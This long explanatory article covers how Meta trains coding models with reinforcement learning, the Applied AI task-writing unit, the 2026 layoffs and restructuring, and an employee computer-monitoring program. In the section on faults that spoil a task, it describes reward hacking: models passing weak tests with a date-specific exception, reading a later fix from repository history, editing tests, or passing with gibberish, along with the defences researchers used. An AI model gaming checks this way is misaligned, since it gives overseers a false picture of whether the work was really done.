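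The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make everything the model wrote in the passing attempts more likely and everything it wrote in the failing ones less likely, in proportion to the advantage. To limit the size of the change, the FAIR team gave the model no further credit once a token's probability had risen by 25% or fallen by 20%. The algorithm doesn't identify which of the many steps in a passing attempt fixed the bug, so it also reinforces the useless ones. The useful steps stand out only after many attempts at many tasks.

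If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, each score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The FAIR team's software skipped such attempts, but Meta had already used computing power to produce them. The training run used as many as 4,608 chips.

The team also changed how much each task counts in GRPO by no longer dividing by the standard deviation. In the example, a pass would then get +0.75 and a failure −0.25. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to tasks that the model almost always passes or almost always fails, because the standard deviation is smallest when nearly all attempts have the same result. With one pass in eight, the division triples every advantage, while with four in eight it only doubles them.

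Scores can also give partial credit. In Code World Model's training, an attempt scored 1 if it passed the hidden tests, 0 if it failed them but its changes closely resembled the reference solution, and −1 otherwise. A group of eight failures can therefore still teach the model something if some closely resembled the reference solution and others didn't.

The FAIR team also collected the model's long attempts that had passed all the tests without tool-use errors, added them to the supervised fine-tuning examples, and restarted reinforcement learning from the improved model. This process was much like the data engine behind SAM, with tests in place of annotators. Over successive rounds, the fine-tuned model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 30% to 37% and then to 43%.

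### Why tasks wear out

With simple pass-or-fail scores, it's easy to calculate how often a task will be useless. If the model solves a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, the chance that all eight have the same result is

p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

| Model's success rate on a task | Chance that all eight attempts get the same score | Groups out of 1,000 that teach the model something |
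|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 149 |
| 10% | 43% | 570 |
| 25% | 10% | 900 |
| 50% | 1% | 992 |
| 75% | 10% | 900 |
| 90% | 43% | 570 |
| 98% | 85% | 149 |

If Applied AI delivers 1,000 tasks that the model solves a quarter of the time, about 900 of them are useful for training on the first pass. Once training has raised the success rate to 98%, only about 149 are useful on each pass, although each pass takes a similar amount of computing. Tasks therefore lose their usefulness faster when training works better.

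A stock of very hard tasks doesn't solve the problem, because a task with a 2% success rate is just as likely to be useless as one with 98%. Meta could make 64 attempts at each task instead of eight, which would cut the chance of seeing no success at a 2% task from 85% to 27% but take eight times as much computing. Tasks that suit the model's current ability are usually better. Later in Code World Model's training, the FAIR team kept only coding tasks that the model solved between 10% and 70% of the time, and chose the harder software-engineering tasks more often.

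Tasks can also go out of date because the work changes. Kan and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that a good coding task would have the model direct several other agents, a way of working they said had not existed seven months earlier.

SAM eventually became good enough to label images on its own. Applied AI's job will end in a similar way only if models learn to write the harder tasks themselves.

### Faults that spoil a task

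Weak tests are the most dangerous fault. If the only fail-to-pass test for the payment program checks February 29, 2028, a model can pass by adding an exception for that one date, a form of cheating that developers call reward hacking. The algorithm can't distinguish this from an honest fix, so the attempt gets the same +1.73 and the model becomes more likely to cheat again.

Some shortcuts don't involve the program itself. A repository's history may include the developer's later fix for the bug, which a model with access to the history can look up. Zhao and colleagues' software therefore deletes all records of later changes before each attempt. A model can also edit the tests, so a careful grader restores the original test files before running them.

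Some of Code World Model's attempts contained gibberish but still passed the tests, so the algorithm reinforced the gibberish. The FAIR team added a filter that rejected any attempt containing a rare token to which the model had assigned a very low probability.

Ambiguous instructions cause the opposite error, in which a good answer fails. If a hidden test checks for a particular error message that the instruction doesn't mention, a correct fix with different wording gets no credit. The model then learns to avoid a good solution, or wastes attempts on a task it can pass only by luck. Instructions can also be too precise. Kan and colleagues criticize a task in GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of office work, that gives more than a thousand words of instructions for making an itinerary. They argue that in real life nobody would write such detailed instructions for an assistant, and the hard part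 would be finding the information in emails and messages.

Evaluation tasks can also leak into training, and the model then scores well on problems it has already practiced. Meta's researchers guard against this by excluding whole repositories from the training data. If they excluded only the 500 test problems, the model could still train on other bugs in the same 12 programs and become familiar with their code.

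Applied AI has to be especially careful to keep its evaluations independent of its training data because Saba gave one team the job of supplying both. Engineers who write both may repeat the same kinds of bugs and tests. A model's score would then improve partly because the model had learned what Meta's engineers tend to ask. The usual protection is to have separate people write the evaluations and to keep their work out of the training system, but it is not publicly known whether Applied AI does this.

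Hurrying makes all these faults more likely. Mechanize, a startup that sells coding tasks, pays its engineers more than $400,000 a year and expects one good task a week from each, according to Kan and colleagues. Some of Applied AI's engineers had to finish two a week. Their tasks may have been simpler, but they might also have needed more time because they were new to the work.

### Tasks that programs can make

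Meta's researchers had been looking for ways to avoid this labor for at least a year before Saba's memo. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) collected 11 million pull requests from GitHub and used a selection of them to train a version of Llama. It scored each attempt between 0 and 1 by how closely its text matched the developer's fix, or −1 if the format was wrong. This method is very cheap because it needs no containers or tests, but a correct fix gets a low score if it looks different from the developer's. The trained model still improved at repairing software, and also at mathematics and other subjects that weren't part of this training.

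Outside Meta, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) made the coding tasks in *SWE-smith* by planting new bugs in working programs. They asked a language model to introduce a mistake, rewrite a function from its description, or undo a real improvement. They also changed code by fixed rules, such as removing a condition, and combined several bugs. Then they ran each program's tests and kept the changes that broke at least one. The 50,000 tasks cost $1,360, or less than three cents each, and took one researcher about 20 hours.

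Kan and colleagues write that leading AI developers pay $5,000 or more for a single decent coding task. That is over 180,000 times the cost of a SWE-smith bug. The two products are very different, since half of the SWE-smith bugs involve about five changed lines or fewer, while the expensive tasks have to be difficult for the world's best models. Still, the price difference shows how much better an engineer's task must be to justify its cost.

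Realistic bugs seem to make better training data, though perhaps not by much. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues made 1,000 tasks with each of four methods and trained a small model on successful solutions from each set. The model trained on reversed real changes solved 9.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Rewritten functions gave 8.8% and rule-based changes 8.6%, both within the margin of error. Only bugs that a language model planted on request did noticeably worse, at 5.7%. Bug reports written by a language model worked about as well as the original ones.

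Zhao and colleagues found a much larger difference when they used the same method to train the same model on three collections. The model scored 64.0% when trained on their own tasks, which agents had built from real pull requests. It scored 54.6% when trained on SWE-smith and 54.8% when trained on SWE-Gym, a hand-curated set of 2,400 real tasks. They concluded that real data is better than synthetic data. But their collection also had the most tasks and covered 5,200 repositories, compared with 128 for SWE-smith and 11 for SWE-Gym, so variety may have mattered as much as realism. People wrote the original fixes as part of their jobs, and agents did nearly all the work of turning those fixes into tasks.

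### A model that writes its own problems

The most direct challenge to Applied AI's method came from within Meta in December 2025. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) used one model in two roles. In the first, it explored a repository, planted a bug and weakened the tests so that they no longer caught it. In the second, it tried to repair the bug, with the removed tests as its only description of what the program should do.

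Software checked that each bug was real. The original program had to pass the tests, the bug had to make enough of them fail, and the weakened tests had to hide some of those failures. Every file the model had changed also had to contribute to the bug. The model's score for planting a bug depended on s, the share of repair attempts that succeeded:

- −1 if the bug failed the checks
- −0.8 if every repair attempt succeeded or none did
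- 1 − 1.8s otherwise

A bug that the model repaired in one of eight attempts scored 0.775, and one that it repaired in seven of eight scored −0.575. The best strategy was therefore to plant bugs that the model could repair, but only rarely. When a repair failed, the researchers sometimes used the broken result as a new, more complicated bug.

The model, an early version of Code World Model, improved by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training it scored higher than a copy trained in the same containers on bug descriptions and tests from people. Self-play also worked better than training on a fixed collection of bugs from earlier self-play, which supports the idea that a model needs new problems as it changes.

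The results were almost as good when the researchers rewarded the model for any valid bug, whatever its difficulty. They suspect that a success rate from a few attempts is too noisy to teach the model how to adjust the difficulty. They also think that tasks that are too easy or too hard make reinforcement learning less efficient but do no harm.

At least one of the researchers worked in Wang's TBD Lab, so MSL presumably knew about the result when Saba announced Applied AI three months later. There were still good reasons not to rely on the result. The model was small by 2026 standards, and the experiment covered only repairs to existing programs. The human-made tasks in the comparison came from public repositories, and nobody had written them to target this model's weaknesses, as Applied AI's engineers are supposed to do. Self-play also depended on people's earlier work. When the researchers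 simply asked the model to plant bugs, it mostly made trivial one-line changes, and it did best when it could also undo real changes from a project's history.

The published results are hard to compare, because the researchers started from different models and allowed different numbers of attempts:

| Work | Where the tasks came from | Number of tasks | Result on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
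| Wei and colleagues, *SWE-RL*, February 2025 | Real fixes, scored by similarity | Selected from 11 million pull requests | 41.0%, choosing from 500 candidate fixes per problem |
| Yang and colleagues, April 2025 | Planted bugs | 50,000, of which about 8,700 used | 40.2%, one attempt |
| *CWM*, September 2025 | Real bug reports and public task sets | 12,600 for software engineering | 65.8%, choosing from several candidates |
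| Wei and colleagues, self-play, December 2025 | Bugs planted by the model in training | New ones throughout training | Up 10.4 points, one attempt |
| Zhao and colleagues, February 2026 | Real fixes, turned into tasks by agents | 100,000, of which 25,000 used | 64.0% |

### Whether thousands of engineers are the right source

The usual argument for human authors, as ddp261 puts it, is that synthetic data works well until a model needs to surpass the systems that produced it. Some of the results above fit this. Zhao and colleagues trained their model on solutions by DeepSeek-V3.2, which scores 73.1% on SWE-bench Verified, and their model reached 64.0%. Yang and colleagues' model learned from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 58.2%, and reached 40.2%.

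But those student models were imitating a teacher. In reinforcement learning, the tests determine what counts as success, so a model can find solutions that no teacher has shown it. The self-play model improved without a stronger model to copy. Any limit here is more likely to come from the tasks and graders, because a model can only practice the kinds of problems that a person or program can pose and check.

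Experienced engineers have the most to offer on work that public repositories rarely include and existing tests seldom cover. Half of Zhao and colleagues' tasks change three files or fewer, and all are in Python. A senior engineer at Meta, by contrast, might spend a week finding out why a service fails only under heavy traffic, or moving a database without interrupting the apps that use it. Someone who has done that work can recreate the situation and describe a good solution.

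Engineers can also write graders for work that tests can't fully check. Kan and colleagues report that most graders are now rubrics, lists of criteria that a person or a model uses to score an answer. They think a model could draft a good rubric given thousands of recordings of people doing the same job, but that a person would still have to review it and decide how much each criterion counts.

It's less clear that Meta needed thousands of people for this. If 3,000 engineers each made one good task a week, they would match Code World Model's 12,600 tasks in just over four weeks, but would need about 33 weeks to match the 100,000 that Zhao and colleagues' agents made. At $5,000 a task, their output would be worth $15 million a week. That assumes every engineer meets Mechanize's standard, which seems optimistic. Kan and colleagues report that the group included 70% of Meta's new engineering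 graduates as well as many senior engineers. The new graduates can't have much experience of how large systems fail, even if they are excellent programmers.

Meta could also have hired more contractors. Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, recorded 2.5 million hours of their work in the second quarter of 2026, equivalent to about 4,800 full-time workers, at an average of more than $100 an hour. Kan and colleagues think that Meta's engineers probably do better work on average, and Zuckerberg reportedly told employees that they were significantly more intelligent than outside contractors. Neither claim is backed by measurements, and a contractor who has spent a year writing tasks may well know more about how models cheat than a more intelligent engineer in their first month of doing so.

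In the summer of 2026 Saba tried collecting training data from engineers without moving them out of their jobs. He asked engineers across Meta to make at least one code change a week with MetaCode, the company's coding agent, according to a memo that The Information reviewed. When the model got something wrong, they were to fix it and submit the correction. He wrote that their use and feedback had already made Muse Spark 1.1 better at coding, and that the corrections would go into the post-training of a model known internally as Watermelon.

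Such corrections are useful because they come from real work and each one begins with something the current model can't do, so nobody has to guess where its weaknesses are. To turn a correction into a task, someone or some program still has to reconstruct the starting point, write the instruction and add tests that accept other good solutions. An engineer with a deadline may also submit a fix that merely works. Saba gave no figure for how much the feedback had helped.

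The published research makes a better case for a small group of specialists than for thousands of full-time task writers. The specialists would write the hardest problems, design graders and check what the agents produce, while programs would generate most of the tasks. But that research used fairly small models and mostly simple repairs, and Applied AI was meant to help Meta's largest models with much harder work. Meta could test whether the findings apply there by training two copies of the same model with equal computing power, one on its engineers' tasks and the other on generated tasks of similar difficulty, but it has not published such a comparison.

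## April and May 2026: compulsory transfers and layoffs

In the second week of April 2026, Meta stopped relying on volunteers for Applied AI and began choosing engineers itself. Saba explained the change in a memo that The Information reported first and Reuters also saw. He wrote that Meta was "now moving to the next phase: scaling the team" and that he had worked with leaders across the company to find strong software engineers for it. When an employee asked about the transfers, he answered that they "aren't optional" because Applied AI was one of Meta's highest priorities and would get its "strongest talent".

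Saba probably had to compel good engineers to transfer because too few had volunteered. Most of Meta's best engineers already had interesting work, and the new job was to improve agents that Saba hoped would eventually do most of that work.

Asking leaders to pick the engineers had an obvious weakness, because leaders had good reason to keep their best ones. The results seem to have been mixed. Gergely writes in *Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI*, an article in a newsletter for software engineers, that he talked to teams that had lost key engineers and knowledge they needed. But the unit also took most of Meta's new engineering graduates, who are unlikely to have proved themselves among the company's strongest engineers yet.

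Meta enlisted hundreds more people in May, according to *Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The article dates the start of the transfers to May, but Saba's memo was already a month old, so this was probably a second round. In an email, Meta told managers to present the unit as "a high priority initiative, directly from Mark" and repeated that nobody could decline. Employees began to call the process the "Draft".

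In April, Meta told its staff that it would lay off 10% of them on May 20. It promised that anyone who joined Applied AI, including the people it had drafted, would keep their jobs, an assurance most of their colleagues did not have.

### Project OT

The transfers were part of a larger plan called Project OT, short for "Organization Transformation". According to *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), a Reuters investigation by Katie Paul, Zuckerberg and his senior executives drew up the plan in January 2026 at their annual retreat at his compound in Hawaii. The investigation was based on internal documents, posts and recordings, and on more than 20 people who knew the company. The executives wanted an "AI native" Meta, in which agents would do much of the daily work of thousands of employees, supervised by smaller, "talent-dense" groups of people.

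Two people familiar with the project told Paul that executives had explored shrinking many teams by up to 60%. Some people on those teams would move to new units, and others would lose their jobs. Meta would also close open positions and push out employees it considered poor performers. It planned to make the changes in two waves, in May and November.

One human resources executive expected the cuts to be at least as big as those of 2022 and 2023, when Meta eliminated about a quarter of its workforce. Meta had 77,986 employees at the end of March 2026, so a quarter would have been about 19,500 people. The May layoffs accounted for about 8,000. Gergely guesses that Meta was planning to lay off 30% to 40% of the company. Meta's leaders called off the second wave before working out how many people to lay off, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*.

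Meta confirmed to Reuters that Project OT existed and that it had planned two waves. It described the project as a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move people to priority work, including producing training data for its models. It said the 60% figure came from scenarios for certain teams, which it declined to name, and that several major units were not involved. According to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, Meta added that the scenarios had always included the option of moving people to other jobs, and that it had never intended to cut 60% of its whole workforce. The company said, "Ultimately, we didn't move forward with every scenario from the exercise."

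This reply is compatible with almost everything in the Reuters investigation, which also described the 60% cuts as scenarios. Some outlets summarized the investigation less carefully, including TechSpot, which wrote that Meta's planning "called for" cuts of that size. Meta's point about moving people to other jobs matters a great deal to those people, but their old teams shrink just as much. A team of 20 that loses eight people to layoffs and four to Applied AI is 60% smaller.

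In a June memo quoted in News Times' *Zuckerberg says Meta made mistakes in AI workforce shift* (2026), Zuckerberg described a second use for Applied AI, apart from making data. He wrote that creating new roles "allowed us to shrink the size of teams", because Meta could transfer some people back if it had cut too deeply. He wrote this after weeks of protest, when he had reason to make the transfers sound reversible. But if Meta was already thinking this way in April, it would help explain why the company gave up on volunteers, who could come from any team, when it wanted to decide which teams would shrink.

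### Pods of three to five "builders"

Some of the ideas behind Project OT predated the January retreat. In 2025 Alex Schultz, the chief data officer, and Naomi Gleit, the head of product, visited Asia and admired how startups there had organized themselves around AI. Gleit told Reuters that practices in Meta's Singapore office had "inspired some of the teams in California and New York", and that many of the ideas had come from the bottom up.

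The same year, Ime Archibong, a vice president of product management, started a pilot with five "tech pods", each with two or three engineers and a designer. Each pod had four weeks to build a prototype, instead of planning in six-month cycles. Archibong compared this to the fast break in basketball, which lets a team take more and better shots.

By October, according to Arise News' *Meta’s AI Workforce Revolution Falters As Zuckerberg Scraps Second Layoff Wave*, Meta had an internal "AI-Native Playbook" that recommended the model to other teams. Pods of three to five people would replace product teams of 10 to 20 specialists. Engineers, designers and product managers would share the title "builder", and "agent-assisted analysis" would help set their daily priorities. Layers of middle management would disappear, and each unit head would oversee 30 to 50 people with support from human resources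 staff and "AI systems". Meta declined to explain to Reuters what it meant by "AI systems".

Meta then tried the pods on a larger scale in Reality Labs, the division Saba came from. About 1,000 people working on developer tools there received the titles "AI Builder", "AI Pod Lead" or "AI Org Lead", according to The Decoder's *Meta tests new way of working with "AI-native pods" to boost productivity*. By June 2026, at least 11 Meta units had introduced some version of the pods.

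The number of jobs the pods would eliminate depends on how much of a team's work each pod takes over. If one pod takes over all of it, the cut could range from 50% (from ten people to five) to 85% (from 20 to three), so 60% would be fairly mild. But a team of 15 could also split into three pods of five without anyone having to leave. Gergely interprets an internal presentation that Reuters published to mean that one pod would do the work of a whole team.

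The case for small teams is that they need less coordination. A team of 15 has 105 pairs of people who might have to talk to each other, and a team of four has six. If agents write most of the code, four people may also be able to produce as much as 15 once did.

But a team also has to keep its software running. Gergely argues that a pod of five is too small for on-call duty, in which one engineer is available at any hour to fix failures, because at least six engineers need to share it. If one member is on vacation, another is sick and a third has an appointment, a pod of five is down to two people, while a team of 15 can carry on almost as usual. Junior engineers in a pod also have fewer colleagues to learn from. He agrees with Meta that startups are getting by with smaller teams, but those companies grew slowly and never had to break up a working team. Several pods could share on-call duty,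 but their members would then have to know each other's software, and the small pods would save less coordination.

Under what Meta called a "village approach", pod leads ran the pods' daily work without formal authority over anyone, and the unit head remained the manager. One pod lead, who had no access to the tools that managers use to rate staff, complained in an internal post, "I'm not going through manager training". Spicer had warned that very large groups produce informal leaders whom nobody has appointed. Meta appointed its pod leads, but their colleagues still had to take disputes over pay or ratings to a manager responsible for dozens of other people.

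Applied AI's maximum of 50 people per manager was also the top of the Playbook's range for unit heads. Saba was therefore probably following a design that Meta had already chosen for much of the company, though the ratio seemed eccentric to outsiders in March. He applied it to a new unit, and after April most of the people in that unit had not asked to be there.

### May 18 to 20

Reuters reported in March that Meta was considering layoffs of 20% or more, a report the company dismissed as "speculative". In April Meta announced the 10% cut. Reuters attributed the layoffs partly to the cost of AI infrastructure, and later that month Meta raised its forecast for 2026 capital spending to between $125 billion and $145 billion. Even if each job cost Meta $500,000 a year, cutting 8,000 of them would save $4 billion a year, only about 3% of the forecast. People who talked to Reuters about the planning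 said Meta also intended to spend some of the savings on large pay packages for top AI engineers.

On Monday, May 18, chief people officer Janelle Gale told staff in a memo that Meta was moving 7,000 people to new AI initiatives and eliminating management roles. She wrote that many parts of the company could now work with "a flatter structure" and smaller teams that had "more ownership". Reuters' *Exclusive-Meta lays out details of May 20 restructuring in internal document* (2026) names four destinations. Applied AI and the Agent Transformation Accelerator would develop agents to do tasks that employees were then doing. Central Analytics would measure productivity and supply data for developing the agents. Gale promised details soon about the fourth group, Enterprise Solutions.

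All four units would have fewer layers of management than the rest of Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta shifts 7,000 employees into four new AI units* (2026). Some employees had already moved, and others would learn of their transfers on Wednesday, the day of the layoffs. Together, the transfers and layoffs affected about 15,000 people, or 19% of the workforce.

Meta had also closed 6,000 unfilled positions, which left fewer openings within the company for employees who were about to lose their jobs.

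On Monday, Reuters still expected further deep cuts later in the year. On Tuesday night, hours before the layoffs began, Zuckerberg met senior executives and stopped the planning for cuts in November.

The layoffs began with emails sent at 4 a.m. on Wednesday in Singapore. People in Britain, the United States and elsewhere received theirs early that morning in their own time zones. Gale had told employees to work from home, so the offices were mostly empty. Americans who lost their jobs received 16 weeks of base pay, two more weeks for each year they had worked at Meta, and 18 months of health coverage. Meta spokesperson Erica Sackin confirmed that day that the company had notified everyone affected, according to NPR's *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (2026), but she would not say which teams were growing or shrinking.

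Paul could not establish why Zuckerberg canceled the November wave. By May 19 employees were protesting openly, internal data suggested that agents were not raising productivity as much as Meta had hoped, and some investors were asking what the company's spending had achieved. These pressures all predated that night, but the layoffs gave Zuckerberg a reason to decide then, because the remaining employees would want to know whether they were next. He wrote to them afterward that he did "not expect other company-wide layoffs this year", which he could hardly have written while Meta was preparing a second wave.

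But his promise still allowed Meta to cut individual teams in 2026 or make company-wide cuts in 2027, as Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* points out. Calling off the November layoffs also did not undo the transfers.

Accounts differ on how much the transfers and layoffs shrank the teams that people left. By the end of May, some engineering units were as much as 30% smaller, according to TechSpot's summary of the Reuters investigation. Gergely's estimate is higher, with infrastructure and product teams losing 20% to 30% of their engineers to AI training work, on top of the layoffs, and some teams shrinking by 30% to 40%. Both may be right, because a unit contains many teams and some will have lost more than the unit's average. On either account, some teams lost a far larger share of their people than the 10% in Meta's public announcement.

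### How many people Applied AI had

Published figures for the unit's size range from 2,000 to 7,000, mainly because they come from different dates and some include other groups.

Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026), based on Gale's memo, reported that the 7,000 people were moving to "one of several new groups". Applied AI was one of those groups. A few weeks later, WIRED's *‘Tell Him He’s a Piece of Shit’* (2026) reported that Applied AI had about 6,500 engineers and product managers. In September, Tronco's Fortune article *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (2026) said all 7,000 had moved to Applied AI.

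| Source | Date in 2026 | Number | Who the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | May 20 | About 2,000 | Saba's team |
| Bloomberg | May 18 | 7,000 | People moving to all the new groups |
| WIRED | June | About 6,500 | Applied AI |
| Tronco | September 12 | About 7,000 | People Meta moved to Applied AI |

Tronco's figure is probably a mistake, since Gale's memo gives the same number as the total for four groups. The other figures are consistent. The New York Times reported about 2,000 people on the day of the layoffs, probably without counting those who learned of their transfer that morning. If the unit then grew to 6,500, about 4,500 people joined in late May and June.

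The Next Web's *Meta moves 7,000 people into AI roles* notes that Meta did not disclose how it divided the 7,000. Gale's total included some transfers that had already happened. The figures suggest that Applied AI received between 4,500 of the 7,000, if that total included none of the unit's first 2,000 members, and 6,500, if it included all of them. That leaves 500 to 2,500 for the other three groups. The true division is probably between these extremes, because the first 2,000 included both volunteers and draftees. This range assumes that all the later arrivals came from elsewhere in Meta. Any new graduates who went straight into the unit would reduce Applied AI's share of the 7,000.

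The best estimate for the unit's size in June is therefore about 6,500. Meta reported 75,472 employees at the end of that month, including about 8,000 who were leaving in the layoffs. Without them it had about 67,500, so nearly one in ten of the remaining employees worked for Saba. His April memo had asked for software engineers, but by June the unit also had product managers, and some of its individual contributors had been managers before the transfer.

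### The employees' lawsuit

Twenty-six Meta employees sued the company in July 2026 over how it chose people for the May layoffs. According to Tronco, they allege that Meta used internal AI systems and data from monitoring employees' activity, and that this disproportionately targeted people on medical, parental or family leave.

Software could have this effect without anyone intending it. Suppose a program ranked engineers by the number of code changes they made from January to April. Someone on parental leave for three of those months would have about a quarter as many as an equally productive colleague, and would rank near the bottom unless the program adjusted for months worked. A manager who saw only the ranking wouldn't know why. The employees would still have to show that Meta used such a measure to choose whom to lay off. American law generally forbids companies to dismiss people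 for taking protected leave, but it allows layoffs that would have included them even if they had not taken leave.

Meta told Reuters in August that performance ratings and promotions "were and are made by people, not AI". The statement answered questions about the reorganization, not the lawsuit, and did not mention layoffs. It would be true even if those people had relied on scores from an AI system. The claims in the lawsuit were still allegations when Tronco described the case in September, and she reported no ruling.

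## June 2026: staff protest and management's response

By June 2026 about 6,500 people worked in Applied AI, and most of them had not asked to join. The press reported their complaints alongside anger about the May layoffs and about a separate program that recorded what employees did on their computers. These grievances had different causes, and Meta responded to them differently, but many articles presented them as a single story.

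### What employees said about the work

Employees spent much of their time writing puzzles and coding problems for AI models to solve, according to The Free Press Journal and Tech Brew's *Meta’s move-fast-and-break-morale era*. Some complained that their priorities changed from week to week, and TechSpot reports that employees used internal posts to criticize the work as repetitive. One employee told WIRED, "It's literally the gulag," and added, "You have zero purpose in life all of a sudden."

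The comparison to the gulag, the Soviet system of forced-labor camps, makes more sense as a complaint about having no choice than as a literal description, since Meta's engineers were well paid and could resign. For most of Meta's history, engineers had picked their own teams.

It is hard to know how many people in the unit felt this way. The Free Press Journal's headline includes the claim that "most people find the work soul crushing", but nobody has published a survey of Applied AI. The New York Times talked to 13 current and former employees for its article about the layoffs, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted. Even if all 13 had worked in Applied AI, they would have been 0.2% of it. Unhappy employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter.

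Still, the complaint was probably common. Gergely Orosz, whose newsletter for software engineers has described teams losing key people to the unit, wrote in 2022 that individual impact was the "bread and butter" of working at Facebook, and he repeats that description in *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?* (2026). An engineer on Instagram can release a feature and see how many people use it, but one who writes a training problem usually can't tell whether it improved the model. If 3,000 engineers each finish two problems a week, one person's share is two in 6,000, and the model that trains on them may not come out for months.

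The engineers also knew the problems were for training AI systems. TechSpot reports that employees across Meta worried they were training systems that would eventually replace them. The worry was reasonable, because Saba had said in March that he wanted agents to do most of the work of building Meta's products.

Defenders of the unit, such as the SemiAnalysis researchers, mostly argued that the work was difficult and valuable. Meta believed that its own engineers were better suited to it than contractors. The Next Web also cites Forbes contributor Jon Markman, who argues that every leading AI developer is trying to get training data and task environments, and that the Scale AI deal was mainly a way to secure them.

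Both sides could be right, since a job can be valuable to the company and still make the person doing it miserable. The startup Mechanize pays engineers well to write similar tasks, which suggests that some good engineers will do this work willingly. But Mechanize's engineers applied for the job, while Meta gave it to people who had specialized in something else, without asking them.

### The program that recorded employees' computers

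On Tuesday, April 21, a research scientist at Meta told colleagues about the Model Capability Initiative (MCI) in an internal channel for MSL. The software would record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites on the computers of employees in the United States. It would also take occasional screenshots. Reuters saw the memo, and BusinessWorld carried its report. (Outlook Business (2026) calls the program the "Model Compatibility Initiative", which appears to be a mistake.)

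MCI was separate from Applied AI, though both supplied training data. Applied AI's engineers worked full-time creating problems to train the models, whereas MCI collected data from employees while they did other work, so it took up none of their time. The scientist wrote that employees could help the models improve "simply by doing their daily work".

The aim was to train agents that can operate a computer as a person does. Such an agent gets an instruction and a picture of the screen, chooses an action, such as clicking at a certain point or typing a word, then gets a picture of the new screen and repeats the process. The internet has plenty of text telling people to choose their country from a dropdown menu, but far fewer records of someone moving the pointer to the menu, opening it, scrolling down and clicking on the right line. The memo listed dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts among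 the things Meta's models struggled with.

A recording provides training examples that pair a screenshot of what the person saw with the click or keystroke that followed. Developers can use these pairs to train a model to predict the action from the screen, much as pretraining teaches it to predict the next word of a text. Neither part is much use alone, because a click 600 pixels from the left edge has no clear meaning without the screenshot.

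Small weaknesses matter because office tasks have many steps. Suppose a task takes 50 actions and a single wrong one ruins it. An agent that gets each action right 95% of the time will finish the task about 8% of the time. The completion rate rises to 61% if the agent gets each action right 99% of the time, and to 95% if it does so 99.9% of the time. Real agents can notice some of their mistakes and go back, so these figures are too pessimistic, but they show why a company might put a lot of effort into teaching agents to use dropdown menus.

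Recordings show what somebody did but not what they were trying to achieve, and they include wrong turns and interruptions. A person or another model has to work out where each task begins and ends and whether it succeeded. Bosworth also hoped to use corrections. In a memo the day before the announcement, quoted by BusinessWorld, he wrote that agents should notice by themselves when a person had stepped in to correct them, and learn from it.

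Roytburg (2026) reported in Fortune that other AI developers were also looking for data from workplaces. Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, pointed out that Facebook and Instagram users had long accepted such monitoring as a condition of using the apps, and that it now applied to Meta's employees.

### Objections to the recording

The program recorded keystrokes and screenshots, which can reveal details that employees wanted to keep private, such as passwords, messages to a doctor or a colleague's salary. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said that the company had safeguards for "sensitive content", but did not explain what they excluded. He also said that Meta would use the data only to train models and not to assess performance. Employees could not verify this claim, which came a month before the layoffs, and 26 of them later alleged in their lawsuit that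 Meta had used monitoring data to choose whom to dismiss.

American employees had little legal protection. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that federal law doesn't limit how employers surveil workers, and that state laws at most require employers to tell them about it in general terms. Valerio De Stefano, a law professor at York University in Toronto, thought European law would probably prohibit the program. German courts, for example, allow employers to log keystrokes only in exceptional circumstances, such as when they suspect a serious crime. These restrictions may be why Meta recorded only employees in the United States.

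At first, employees could not opt out of the tracking. "There is no option to opt out of this on your work provided laptop," Bosworth wrote, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*. Employees started a petition, which had more than 1,000 signatures by May 20, more than 1,500 by early June and more than 1,600 by mid-June. Some compared the company to an "Employee Data Extraction Factory". Others complained that the software drained their batteries and sent so much data that their home internet usage shot up.

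On June 2, in a partial concession, Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in MSL, let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for an exemption (Paul, 2026, *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns*). Full exemptions were for a narrower group that included some remote workers (Tolomia, 2026, *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash*). A pause helps someone who is about to log in to their bank, but it doesn't help much when a private message appears unexpectedly.

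Kasriel also wrote that Meta remained "confident in the privacy protections we put in place at launch", which had been through several layers of review. Sixteen days later, on June 18, Meta learned that employees' recorded data was open to other employees. The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) describes the exposed data as sensitive and readable by anyone at the company. Meta's first attempt to fix the flaw failed, Outlook Business reports, and an employee filed an urgent incident report. Meta paused the whole program on June 22.

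Meta said it had found no evidence that anyone had improperly accessed the data, according to SQ Magazine (2026). Kasriel set conditions for restarting the program and said Meta had already collected enough data to judge whether the program worked. Six weeks of protest had led Meta to grant most employees a 30-minute pause in the recording, which it later stopped for everyone because of a security flaw.

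### How widespread the discontent was

Morale at Meta fell sharply, as measured by Pulse, the company's half-yearly staff survey. The share of favorable responses dropped from 74% to 55%, according to TechSpot's summary of the Reuters investigation.

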